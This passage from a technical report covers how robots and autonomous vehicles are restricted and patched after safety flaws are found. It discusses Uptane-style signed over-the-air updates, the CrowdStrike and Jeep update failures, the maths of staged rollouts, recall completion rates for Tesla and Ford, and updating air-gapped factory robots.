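Cruise's software made cars pull over because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. In that crash, though, the car should have stayed where it was. A simple rule, whether to always stop at once or always clear the road, will sometimes be wrong.

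Stopping a vehicle can also cause problems. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole, which kept it out of the water but blocked one of the few passable lanes. One stationary car is mostly a nuisance, but if an operator ordered hundreds to stop at once, they could block fire engines from much of a city centre. It is usually safer to let cars finish their trips and return to a depot without accepting new ones, unless the flaw makes even that drive too dangerous.

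Robots that carry things need similar care. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting power at once, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping under control with the power still on. Cutting power at once can be right for a saw, but a humanoid robot that needs its motors to balance may fall over, perhaps onto someone. An arm holding a heavy part above a worker must keep its grip. A robot lifting a patient out of bed should set the patient down safely before disabling further lifts.

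For such machines, the normal remote order should therefore be to start no new task. An immediate stop should be reserved for cases where continuing would be worse than stopping. The machine also needs a safe way to finish its current task, which is difficult if the flaw affects the software it would use to do so. A nurse or technician beside the robot may have to take over.

Remote stopping creates a security risk too. DJI's servers once accepted one owner's token for nearly 7,000 vacuums. A similar mistake in a system for stopping robots could let a stranger halt thousands of them, perhaps while some were holding patients.

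### Machines that customers own

A company that sells its robots can seldom restrict them the way Waymo restricts its own cars. It may have no way to send the order, or no right under the sales contract to disable the machine. It usually can't see what the robot is doing, so it can't tell whether a sudden stop would make it drop a load.

Who bears the cost of a restriction also varies. Waymo loses its own revenue when it suspends freeway rides, but when a maker disables a hospital's robots, the hospital has to find staff to do their work and may demand compensation. Some owners would probably disconnect their machines to avoid a restriction, and those machines then couldn't receive the fix.

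Sellers therefore tend to rely on advice. The form carmakers use to report recalls to NHTSA lists two standard warnings to owners, "Do Not Drive" and "Park Outside", but owners can ignore both. A seller can also limit the spread of a flaw without restricting existing users. When Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 over its Full Self-Driving Beta driver-assistance software, it stopped giving the software to new users until a fix was ready, but drivers who already had it could keep using it.

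A maker could agree on stronger powers with customers before the sale. A contract might let the maker disable one function, such as lifting people, after someone at the site confirms that no robot is lifting anyone. For some machines, a regulator can impose the restriction on every owner at once, as aviation authorities did in November 2025 when they grounded Airbus A320-family aircraft until airlines had corrected a flight-control problem.

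## How an over-the-air update is delivered safely

A restriction can end once the remedy is working on the machine. For on-board software, the remedy is usually an over-the-air update, which can repair or break thousands of units in a night. Makers therefore require a series of checks before a finished fix runs on a moving machine, and most of these checks add to patch latency.

### From build to rollback

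Suppose a maker has fixed the route planner that confused feet with metres and must now update 2,000 hospital delivery robots. The delays in this table are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Failure it prevents | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Engineers turn the corrected code into one numbered release | Confusion about which software a robot runs | Under an hour |
| Regression test | They rerun old tests in simulation and on real robots | A fix that breaks something else | Days to weeks |
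| Signing | Authorised staff sign the release with secret keys | Forged or altered software | Minutes, or a day if key holders must meet |
| Selection | A server matches the release to each robot's parts and current software | Software that doesn't suit the robot | Seconds, if the records are right |
| Download | The robot fetches the file in the background | Taking the robot out of service to wait for a file | Minutes to days |
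| Verification | The robot checks the signatures and the file | Installing a damaged or forged file | Seconds |
| Installation | The robot writes the release to a spare part of its storage | A half-written system after a power cut | Minutes |
| Activation | The robot restarts into the new software when docked | A change of software in mid-task | Hours, until the robot is idle |
| Health check | The robot tests its sensors, brakes and connection | A broken robot going back to work | Minutes |
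| Rollback, if needed | The robot returns to its old software | A robot that nobody can use | Minutes, but the flaw comes back |

Regression testing usually takes longest, because finding rare failures takes many trials. Even after twenty trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on machines that act in the physical world.

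A spare section of storage, called a partition, makes a quick rollback possible. The robot runs from partition A while it writes the new release to partition B, then restarts from B. If B doesn't start, or the health check fails, a small start-up program switches back to A. Nobody has to visit the robot as long as this program still works.

A health check at the dock can miss many problems. A robot may start, connect and report normal sensor readings but still brake too late with a full load. The first few trips after an update should therefore count as part of the check, preferably with someone watching.

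Rollback can't undo physical damage, and some components, such as the electronics that drive a motor, may not accept their old software. If the update was a safety fix, rollback also restores the original flaw, so the operator has to bring back the interim restriction.

### Why one stolen key should not be enough

A digital signature lets a machine check where a file came from. The maker computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and the machine checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the check fails. But anyone who steals the secret key can sign malicious software that every machine will accept.

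With earlier update systems, carmakers had to choose between keeping the key that signs updates online or offline, according to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017). If the key is on a connected server, the server can sign a different set of updates for each car on demand, but an intruder can use the key too. A key kept offline, perhaps on a USB stick in a safe, is much harder to steal, but someone has to fetch it for each signature, which makes it impractical to tailor updates to millions of cars.

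Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicles, uses both offline and online keys. An image repository stores all the approved software and a list of each file's size and hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. People sign this list with offline keys. A second server, the director repository, looks up which computers a particular car contains and uses online keys to sign a list of what they should install. The car's main computer accepts a file only if its entries in the two lists match.

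An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose only among genuine files, but could still send a car an old version with a known flaw or two versions that don't work together. Someone who steals keys to the image repository can get a malicious file onto the approved list, but the director still has to select it for a car. Uptane's deployment guide nevertheless treats this theft as more serious than a takeover of the director, presumably because the director could select the malicious file without any sign that something was wrong.

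Each repository also divides signing among four roles:

- The root role signs the list of valid public keys and can replace a stolen key.
- The targets role signs the description of each file, including its hash.
- The snapshot role signs a record of which descriptions belong to the same release, which makes it harder to mix versions.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived notice of whether anything is new. If the notice expires after a day, an attacker who blocks updates can't pass off an old list as current for long.

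For the most important roles, the guide recommends requiring several keys. For example, a change to the root list might need keys from five of eight administrators, and the image repository's targets list might need three of four keys. This protects against the theft of a single key, but it can delay an urgent fix if the key holders are asleep or travelling.

Uptane gives weaker protection to the small computers inside a car that are too slow for its full procedure. These may check only one signature from the director. An attacker who stole the director's signing key and could send messages inside the car could install malicious software on them. These computers also have no secure way to replace a stolen key over the air. After a break-in at the director, the guide advises carmakers to consider updating every vehicle by hand, for example at a dealership, which could take months.

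Many robots have much less protection than this. A robot that doesn't check signatures will install any file in the right format. Encryption isn't enough if every robot contains the same secret key, because someone who extracts the key from one robot can prepare altered software for all of them. A public key is safer to store in a robot because it can be used to check signatures but not to create them. Unitree's updates have a weakness of this sort, which Makris and AHA! published in February 2026. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it appeared to affect all the company's current models, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge.

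Protection against old software can slow the rollback of an update, especially an urgent security fix. Under Uptane, each file can carry a release counter, and a car rejects any file with a lower number than the one it has. The guide recommends raising the counter when going back would be dangerous, as after a security fix. If that fix then stops the car from starting reliably, the maker can't resend the old file until someone uses offline keys to give it a new counter.

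### CrowdStrike and Jeep: updates that did the harm

Signing an update doesn't protect against the maker's own mistakes. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. It released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, as estimated in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

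CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule in Falcon, whose definition listed 21 inputs while the code supplied only 20. Tests and earlier files had used a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July file was the first to require a specific value for that input, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

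CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the July file as configuration data, which it sent out without staging so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Running an older version didn't protect customers if that version dated from February or later. A robot maker could easily make the same mistake by testing new code carefully but sending out maps or model weights with less care because they are classed as data.

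Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't fix those that had crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the repair, which involved starting a machine in Windows' safe mode and deleting the file. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of Falcon installations were online. Offices and airports have technicians, but if an update left household robots in a similar state, most owners would probably have to send them back or wait for a visit.

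The Jeep update of October 2025 was much smaller but more dangerous for each machine. It changed the infotainment system in plug-in hybrid Jeeps. Some Wrangler 4xe owners lost power while driving and others had to have their cars towed, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The new software disrupted communication between the module that connects the car to the outside world and the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and that processor could then reset on the road. Testing the infotainment system alone might well have missed the fault.

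According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which covers 24,238 Wranglers, the manufacturer, FCA US, received its first reports on Friday 10 October, the day of the release. It opened a safety investigation on Tuesday 14 October. The same day, NHTSA called to say it had over 200 complaints, and Canada's regulator wrote about seven more. FCA US decided on a recall on 16 October. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

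By 17 October the company had stopped the loss of power by changing its "backend policy", apparently a server-side fix. The permanent remedy took longer. FCA US planned to start sending owners a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, on 25 November, 46 days after the release, and the letter still referred to a remedy that was not yet available.

Going back to the old software also solved the problem. The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes* notes that this was safe because the update hadn't fixed anything critical. If the update had fixed a brake defect, owners would have had to choose between two dangerous versions of the software or stop driving their cars.

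### How many machines to update first

In a staged rollout, the maker updates a small group of devices, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike now does this for the kind of file that caused its outage, releasing each new file to one group at a time, with a waiting period after each group.

Releasing an update to a small group first catches common failures much more reliably than rare ones. If an update breaks a share p of units, independently of one another, the chance that a group of n units shows no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An update that passed this first stage would then break about ten units in a fleet of 10,000.

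| Size of first group | Chance of seeing no failure if 1 unit in 1,000 breaks | Chance if 1 unit in 100 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Practically zero |

To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 vehicles, a maker has to send the update to a first group of almost 3,000. That is more than three-quarters of the 3,871 cars Waymo updated in June 2026. Makers with small fleets therefore can't rely on staged updates to find rare faults, and have to find them in testing or accept some of them.

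The Jeep fault was common enough that a staged rollout could have helped. Owners filed over 200 complaints about 24,238 cars, or roughly one for every 120. At that rate, updating a first group of 500 cars would have led to about four complaints in the same four days, and the other cars could have kept their old software. The failure rate was presumably higher than the complaint rate, since not every owner complains to a regulator.

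The formula also assumes that the first group resembles the rest of the fleet. If an update fails only on robots with an older gripper, a first group without that gripper will show no failures. *Physical AI* recommends choosing robots that cover all the hardware in use, comparing them with others still on the old release, and setting the pass criteria beforehand. It also advises reporting results separately for each hardware version, because an improved average can hide a version that got worse. Timing matters too, because a summer trial won't reveal a fault that appears only on ice, however many cars take part.

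Delaying an update that fixes a dangerous flaw can lead to more injuries. Suppose 10,000 robots have a flaw that injures one person per 100,000 robot-days. Delaying the fix for nearly all of them by a week adds about 70,000 robot-days of exposure, or 0.7 expected injuries. Suppose also that 5% of updates contain a serious fault, and that each robot the fault breaks has a 1% chance of injuring someone.

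A fault that breaks one robot in 1,000 would break ten robots and cause 0.1 expected injuries. Since only 5% of updates have such a fault, waiting a week prevents at most 0.005 injuries, far fewer than the 0.7 it causes. A fault that breaks every robot would cause 100 injuries, or 5 after allowing for the 5% chance, so it is well worth catching. But a trial on a hundred robots would probably reveal it within hours, and a six-hour trial causes only 0.025 expected injuries.

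These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold fairly widely. Even for an urgent fix, a short first stage is usually worthwhile because it catches faults that would disable the whole fleet. Long later stages can reveal rarer faults, but may do more harm than good while a dangerous flaw remains. An interim restriction makes waiting safer. If it prevents 90% of the danger, expected injuries during the week's wait fall from 0.7 to 0.07, and parking the robots reduces them to zero.

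Makers have another reason to hurry with security fixes, because attackers can use the first group's patch to find the flaw while other units are still waiting. Uptane lets makers encrypt updates, which makes the patch harder to study, but an attacker who owns one of the updated machines may still be able to extract the new software.

### Sending a new model to mixed machines

Repairing a learned behaviour often means sending new model weights, and the files can be very large. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Downloading it takes about an hour and a half over a 20-megabit-per-second connection, and a robot with weak Wi-Fi may need all night. Keeping the old model for rollback takes another 14 gigabytes of storage.

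Makers can shorten downloads by sending a delta update, which contains only what has changed. This works well for ordinary code, where a fix may alter a few lines. But retraining a model can change nearly all of its weights, and the delta is then about as big as the model. The server also needs a record of exactly which version each machine has, because a delta applied to the wrong version produces a useless file.

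Very small devices may not have room for a spare partition. In *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that two copies of the software need twice the memory and that switching between them often requires a restart, which is a problem for a medical monitor. They also cite typical delays of three to six months before fixes to two common operating systems for small devices reach those devices.

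StackPatch repairs a program while it runs. When the processor reaches the faulty code, it triggers its error-handling mechanism, which runs a small patch and then returns to the program. Its developers fixed 102 published vulnerabilities this way on three types of processor. Each repair took fewer than 260 clock cycles, or under three millionths of a second on a 100-megahertz processor. The method suits flaws in a few lines of code, but it cannot replace sending new weights when the fault is spread across a model.

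Mixed hardware complicates updates even when the download is small. A model learns to control a particular body using particular cameras, but two robots sold under the same name may differ in camera position, gripper wear or motor settings. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that a release list everything the weights depend on, including how the robot prepares camera images, the units for its movements, the motor firmware and the supported hardware. If new weights give distances in centimetres and the old controller reads them as millimetres, the robot will move the wrong distance, even if the model's decision was correct and both files have valid signatures. Each robot also needs its own calibration.

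### SwarmUpdate: passing a model from drone to drone

Drones working far from any network may have to get the update from one another. *SwarmUpdate* (Geng, Givigi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical swarm patrolling remote mountains when unexpected snow makes its image-recognition model unreliable. Headquarters retrains the model and sends out one drone, the Updater, with the new version.

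The drones in the swarm are grouped by type, and each group has a leader. The leaders fly to the Updater, receive the file piece by piece and confirm each piece. They then return and pass the file to their followers in the same way. Drones that need the update keep working until their leader returns, and the rest ignore it.

The researchers tested SwarmUpdate in simulation with 20 to 500 drones and up to 75% of messages lost. With 500 drones, the swarm finished updating 78.3% faster on average than with SOUL, an earlier method in which drones visit the Updater in turns, and 47.7% faster than with Gossip, in which each updated drone rebroadcasts the file to its neighbours. SOUL is slower because only 18 drones fit around the Updater at once, so updating the 250 drones that needed the new model takes 14 rounds. SwarmUpdate needs only two, one for leaders and one for followers. However, it sent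 87.7% more data than SOUL on average, which uses battery power.

The second part of SwarmUpdate makes the file smaller by freezing some of the model's layers during retraining, so their weights don't change and needn't be sent. The researchers tried this on a small model that recognises five kinds of weather, with snow as the new one.

| Layers frozen | Update size | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on snow |
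|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 MB | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| 4 of 8 | 2.4 MB | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| 6 of 8 | 1.5 MB | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.8 MB | 67.6% | 62.8% |

Freezing seven layers cut the time to update a swarm of 200 by about 72%, but accuracy fell most on snow, which the update was meant to teach the model to recognize. The tradeoff looks poor for a model this small. At the simulated speed of one megabit per second, the smaller file saves about 18 seconds per transfer when no messages are lost, but the model misses snow in nearly one more image out of ten. A single transfer of a 14-gigabyte model at that speed would take 31 hours, so freezing layers might be the only practical option. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a model of that size would lose.

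The simulation also favored the method. Every drone had some route for receiving messages, and the simulation used ground robots in place of flying ones. Geng and colleagues did not study attacks on the update process, although a hostile drone posing as the Updater could seriously threaten a swarm that doesn't check signatures.

If a follower drone stops responding, its leader removes it from the list and continues, so that one lost drone can't hold up the others. This never happened in the simulation, but in the field the leader could report that its group was finished while the missing drone was still flying with the old model.

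## How quickly fleets install an update

An installation curve plots the share of a fleet that has a fix against time. The median is the time by which half the machines have the fix, and the time to 90% is the time by which nine in ten have it. The tail is the nearly flat end of the curve, where the last machines get the fix slowly or not at all.

The median install time and the time for 90% of a fleet to install an update can both be short even if some units take much longer. If 95% of a fleet installs an update on the first day and the other 5% takes two years, both measures are one day, but the average wait is about 37 days.

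The most complete public figures come from US vehicle recalls. A carmaker must report to NHTSA how many recalled vehicles it has remedied, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more.

### Which vehicles count as remedied

In these reports, "remedied" covers vehicles that the maker repaired, vehicles that it inspected and found not to need the repair, and vehicles that went back into inventory. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula for the completion rate:

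completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

NHTSA can't verify the makers' counts. Counts for over-the-air updates may be more reliable, because a maker can often read a connected car's software version remotely. But a recall may still show as open after a vehicle has installed the update, according to Ford's dealer bulletin *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026).

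### Two Tesla updates and a seat-belt repair

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had too few safeguards against misuse. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added safeguards. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) contains eight successive counts of the cars that received the update. These counts don't measure whether the new safeguards worked.

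In 2024, Tesla sent another update to 1,849,638 cars whose software might not detect an unlatched hood, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) has the same series of counts. For comparison, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) covers 15,869 Teslas that needed a physical repair because a seat belt might come loose from its anchor.

| Quarterly report | Autopilot (over the air) | Hood latch (over the air) | Seat belt (by hand) |
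|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 89.9% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 97.7% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 98.3% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 78.6% |
| 6 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 82.1% |
| 7 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 87.4% |
| Cars left after report 8 | 23,728 | 13,006 | 2,004 |
| Average wait per car between reports 1 and 8 | 18 days | 12 days | 187 days |

Both updates had passed their median before the first report and reached 90% soon after it. The seat-belt repair reached its median around the end of 2023, about 14 weeks after Tesla began notifying owners, and had not reached 90% after eight quarters. The last row of the table averages the wait over every recalled car, including those already fixed by the first report. By that measure, the seat-belt repair was about ten times slower than the Autopilot update and fifteen times slower than the hood-latch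 update.

Letters to owners prompt most repairs in an ordinary recall, but they played little part in Tesla's hood-latch recall. Nine in ten cars had the fix by 30 September 2024, eight days after Tesla's notification date.

### Exposure after March 2024

The number of cars without the Autopilot update fell from 209,254 at the end of March 2024 to 113,627 at the end of June. The average is about 161,000, so the fleet accumulated roughly that many vehicle-quarters of exposure during the quarter. Adding up the same estimate for each quarter through the end of 2025 gives about 403,000 vehicle-quarters, or 101,000 vehicle-years.

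That is an upper estimate for the period. Averaging the figures from the start and end of a quarter assumes a steady pace of installation, but most installations probably came early in the quarter. Tesla also reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported in two years, which is hard to believe of two million cars, so some of the 23,728 that remain have presumably left the road. Finally, vehicle-years count calendar time, although most cars are parked for most of the day and Autopilot is on for only part of the time that they are moving.

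After September 2024, fewer than 2.5% of the cars lacked the update, but they account for about 40% of the 403,000 vehicle-quarters. They were also getting the update more and more slowly. In the last quarter of 2025, only 1,858 of the remaining 25,586 cars received it. If the same share received it each quarter, halving the number left would take more than two years.

The estimate also leaves out the first months of the recall, when exposure may have been greater than in the following 21 months combined. At least 209,254 cars went without the update from January through March 2024, which comes to 52,000 vehicle-years. If almost every installation happened in the last days of March, the figure would be about 508,000. The quarterly counts are compatible with both extremes, so exposure in those three months was somewhere between half and five times the later total.

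The hood-latch update left cars exposed for a total of about 62,000 vehicle-years over its seven quarters, a third less per car than the Autopilot update, even though the two recalls started from almost the same first figure. About 60% of the difference arose before the third report.

### Repairs that need a visit

Tesla's other recalls follow the same pattern. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes twelve Tesla recalls that had reached their eighth report. The five largest were all over-the-air updates, with completion rates of 96.5% to 99.7%. The lowest of these rates was for the Full Self-Driving Beta recall of February 2023, which left about 12,700 cars without the remedy. Apart from the seat-belt recall, the others were small and mostly involved physical repairs, and their completion rates were between 69% and 89%.

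NHTSA advises against comparing completion rates across recalls or makers because parts shortages delay some remedies. That caution is reasonable for any single pair of recalls, but when all of one company's updates finish above 96% and all of its repairs by hand finish below 90%, the most likely explanation is how the remedy reaches the car.

Repairs are even slower across the industry. NHTSA looked at recalls from 2010 to 2022 and found that thirteen major makers, excluding Tesla, had remedied 61% of their recalled vehicles by the fifth quarterly report. The yearly figure ranged from 52% for 2015 to 69% for 2022.

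Over-the-air delivery explains only part of the gap between 61% and Tesla's 98% or 99% at the same stage. Owners of new cars go back to dealers for servicing and warranty work, and dealers have their addresses. Older cars change hands, and their owners tend to use other garages. Among recalls from 2022, the completion rate was 83% when the oldest vehicle was a 2022 model but only 42% when it was a 2015 model. Teslas are younger than most cars on the road, and even the seat-belt recall had reached 79% by its fifth report. For a fleet of that age, over-the-air delivery probably adds closer to 20 percentage points than 40.

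Recalls with late remedies also tend to have lower completion rates. Makers eventually fixed about 80% of the vehicles when they told owners within 60 days of filing a recall that a remedy was available, but only about 50% when the remedy took a year. NHTSA suggests that owners who ask for a repair before one is available may become frustrated and not come back.

Vehicle age probably explains part of that gap. The huge Takata air bag recalls were short of replacement parts, but they also covered some very old cars, which would have had low completion rates anyway. NHTSA's statistical model, based on vehicle age, maker and remedy delay, predicted the completion rate to within ten percentage points for only 61% of recalls. Other influences, such as how dangerous an owner thinks the defect is, must account for much of the remaining variation.

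Delay in releasing a fix should lower the final completion rate less for over-the-air updates than for dealer repairs, since nobody has to make a second trip to the dealer. But every machine in the fleet has the flaw until the fix is released, so a month's delay adds more exposure than many months with 2% of the fleet unpatched.

Software remedies can be slow to reach a fleet. In 2024 Ford recalled 552,188 trucks that could downshift unexpectedly, a fault that dealers correct with new software. After seven quarters, Ford had remedied 52% of the trucks, and mail to another 3% of owners was undeliverable, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V444* (2026). The trucks were about ten years old, which presumably lowered the completion rate too.

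*Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that owners' awareness of a recall is one of the main influences on repair rates. GAO urged NHTSA to update its research, partly because over-the-air repair may change which influences matter. As of January 2026, NHTSA had nearly finished the first steps toward this.

Most vehicle recalls still require a service visit. From early 2022 to mid-2025, makers addressed only 14.7% of US recalls over the air, according to Insurance Journal's *US Vehicle Recalls Reach Highest Level in Over a Year* (2025). Auto Remarketing's *Despite fewer recall campaigns, number of recalled vehicles soars in Q1* reports that 49% of the vehicles recalled in the first quarter of 2026 were eligible for over-the-air updates, but a single Ford recall made up about 38% of all the vehicles recalled that quarter. Without it, the eligible share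 would have been about 18%.

### Ford's recall of 4.38 million vehicles

That Ford recall is a good test of whether Tesla's speed is typical. The module that controls a trailer could lose contact with the vehicle at start-up, leaving the trailer without brake lights, turn signals or, on some vehicles, brakes. Ford estimated that 1% of the 4,381,878 recalled vehicles had the defect.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V104* (2026) contains Ford's account of the recall. A Ford review group learned of the flaw on 21 October 2025 and closed the matter on 6 November, partly because drivers would see a warning before they set off. In December NHTSA told Ford that the flaw might breach the federal lighting standard, and the group reopened its investigation on 20 January 2026. By early February, possibly related warranty claims had risen from 57 to 405. Ford approved a recall on 13 February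 and filed it on the 20th, then added six more models on the 26th, as WardsAuto reported.

Ford released the software in phases. Its dealer bulletin lists 18 March for most models, 7 April for the 2021 F-150, and 29 May for the 2022 Super Duty and the 2022 to 2024 Maverick. If Ford kept to this schedule, the first vehicles could get the fix 148 days after the review group learned of the flaw, and the last after 220 days. The investigation was closed for 75 of those days.

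Ford's documents give different start dates for over-the-air delivery. In the filing, Ford expected to start in May. In a public statement dated 26 February, the day of the amended filing, Ford (2026) promised the update to most vehicles from 17 March, over the air, at a dealer or from a mobile technician. By May, Ford was sending some owners its *Important Recall Notice* (2026), which confirmed that their truck had installed the software and that the recall was closed for that truck.

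An early completion figure supports the March date. *Trailer lighting and brakes may not function/fmvss 108* (2026), a web page that reproduces NHTSA's data, gave a completion rate of 16.12% in late May. That figure is probably older than the page, because the same website's *Unintended brake light illumination/fmvss 108* (2026) gave 11.44% for a small Ford recall, which matches the 277 of 2,422 vehicles that Ford had counted as fixed for the first quarter, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 26V155* (2026). If the 16.12% also dates from the end of March, Ford fixed about 700,000 vehicles in two weeks, more than dealers could plausibly have reprogrammed by hand.

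Ford's 16% can't fairly be compared with Tesla's 90%, because Tesla's first Autopilot count came more than three months after the recall, while Ford's came about two weeks after the first software. Ford's June and September counts would make a better comparison, since every model should have had the software by then.

Ford's earlier recalls say more about its usual pace. autosofttoday's *Ford*, another site that reproduces NHTSA's data, lists completion rates as they stood in late May 2026, which probably means the end of March here too. Seven recalls from 2025 appear to have been eligible for over-the-air repair. These are the four largest:

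| Fault | Filed | Vehicles | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power brake assist | July 2025 | 312,120 | 79.3% |
| Instrument panel failure | August 2025 | 355,656 | 92.5% |
| Instrument panel failure | November 2025 | 229,609 | 68.3% |
| Vehicle may roll away | December 2025 | 272,645 | 25.8% |

Ford's roll-away recall is the closest match to Tesla's Autopilot recall, since both companies filed in December. By the end of the following March, Tesla had fixed 89.7% of its recalled cars and Ford apparently 25.8%. One likely reason is that Ford didn't have the update ready to send. In a recall bulletin to dealers, Ford (2026) listed over-the-air delivery only as "planned", so at that stage owners had to arrange a repair. A recall can count as over-the-air in the statistics long before any vehicle receives the software that way.

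Ford's brake-assist recall was still below 80% complete about eight months after filing, which late release can't easily explain. Tesla's updates had passed 94% by their second report. Ford's owners may be slower to accept updates, or more of their vehicles may lack a good connection, but the completion rates don't distinguish between these causes. Tesla's figures are best read as what a maker can achieve with cars designed around remote updates, so a robot maker planning for its first safety recall would be safer assuming something like Ford's.

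Completion rates in slow recalls keep rising. Ford had fixed 88.7% of the vehicles in a 2022 trailer-brake recall after eight quarters, 93.4% a year later and 96.7% a year after that, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V193* (2026). The number of unrepaired vehicles fell by between 40% and 50% each year, slightly faster than the 37% fall in Tesla's Autopilot recall during 2025.

### What quarterly counts leave out

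Quarterly counts are too infrequent to track a fast update. Waymo's June 2026 update took 13 days to go from the first car to the last, so a quarterly report would have shown only that every car had it. For a flaw that attackers may exploit within days, how quickly cars install the fix in the first two weeks matters more than the count in the eighth quarterly report. Makers don't have to publish those early figures, but they could easily do so, because the server that sends out updates normally records when each car installs them.

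The counts also don't measure whether a remedy works. A car with new software counts as remedied even if the software fails to correct the flaw, so a fleet can reach 99% completion and be no safer than before.

NHTSA's *Recalls Data* covers vehicles, tyres, car seats and other vehicle equipment, but not robot vacuums, warehouse robots or humanoids. The car figures may overstate how quickly household robots get updated. States register cars, so a maker can find the current owner's address, and most owners drive often enough to notice a message on the dashboard. A robot's maker may not know who bought it second-hand. A hospital or warehouse that runs its own fleet could install updates faster than car or household robot owners, because a few technicians can update all the machines on a schedule, much as Waymo does.

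## Machines that updates do not reach

When an installation curve flattens, some of the machines still without the update will get it eventually, and others never will. The remedy depends on why the update hasn't arrived. A reminder may persuade a reluctant owner, but it won't help a robot whose maker has gone bankrupt.

| Why the update doesn't arrive | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Out of network range or in storage | A search robot in a fire station's storeroom | Updating before the next use, or carrying the update to the robot |
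| Deliberately kept off outside networks | Welding robots in a car factory | A planned transfer by hand |
| Owner refuses or postpones it | A laboratory that has built its own software on the old version | Updates that preserve the owner's changes |
| Hardware too old | A car whose computer can't run the latest driving model | A smaller model, a new computer or a permanent restriction |
| Maker bankrupt or support over | A companion robot whose servers have closed | Someone else able to write and sign fixes |
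| Independent copies of a model | A robot-control model that anyone can download | Warnings, and limits outside the model |

Stored machines are the easiest case. A robot that spends two years in a cupboard has a very long patch latency but adds no exposure, because nobody is running it. It becomes dangerous when someone switches it on, because it still has every flaw the maker has fixed since it was stored. If it can connect to a network, it can install the missing updates before it moves.

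Owners' refusal to update is harder to deal with because it is often rational for them. Factory robots are usually essential to production, so operators rarely change their firmware unless a fault stops the line, according to *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021). The owner is certain to lose production time during an update, while a worker would suffer any injury the update might have prevented.

### How an air-gapped site gets an update

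The owner of an air-gapped unit deliberately keeps it off outside networks, so someone has to carry updates to it. The main international guidance on patching industrial equipment is part 2-3 of the IEC 62443 series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015). It advises owners to keep an inventory of every device that can take updates, check regularly for new versions, test patches in realistic conditions and update their records at least quarterly. The supplier tests each patch for compatibility, and then the owner tests it again.

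In a factory with 40 air-gapped welding robots, an update might go like this:

1. The maker sends a notice to a named engineer, who looks up which robots run the affected version.
2. The engineer downloads the signed package on a connected computer and checks the signature.
3. The engineer copies the package to a USB drive that the factory uses for nothing else.
4. A separate computer scans the drive for malware. Someone has to carry new malware definitions to this computer too, so they may be out of date.
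5. Inside the gap, the engineer checks the signature again and installs the update on a test robot, which then runs the factory's usual jobs.
6. In the next maintenance window, when production stops anyway, technicians back up each robot, install the update and check that the robot works.
7. They record each robot's new version and tell the maker, who otherwise can't know that the robots have the fix.

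A valid signature doesn't prove that the package is the latest one, and an isolated robot can't fetch the short-lived notices that Uptane uses to show which version is current. The engineer therefore needs to check the package's version number against the maker's notice, preferably after getting the package and the notice by different routes.

Waiting for a maintenance window usually takes longer than transferring the update. The IEC notes that windows may come quarterly, yearly or less often, and that some critical systems have none. If testing takes 30 days, the average delay is about 76 days with quarterly windows and about 212 days with yearly ones.

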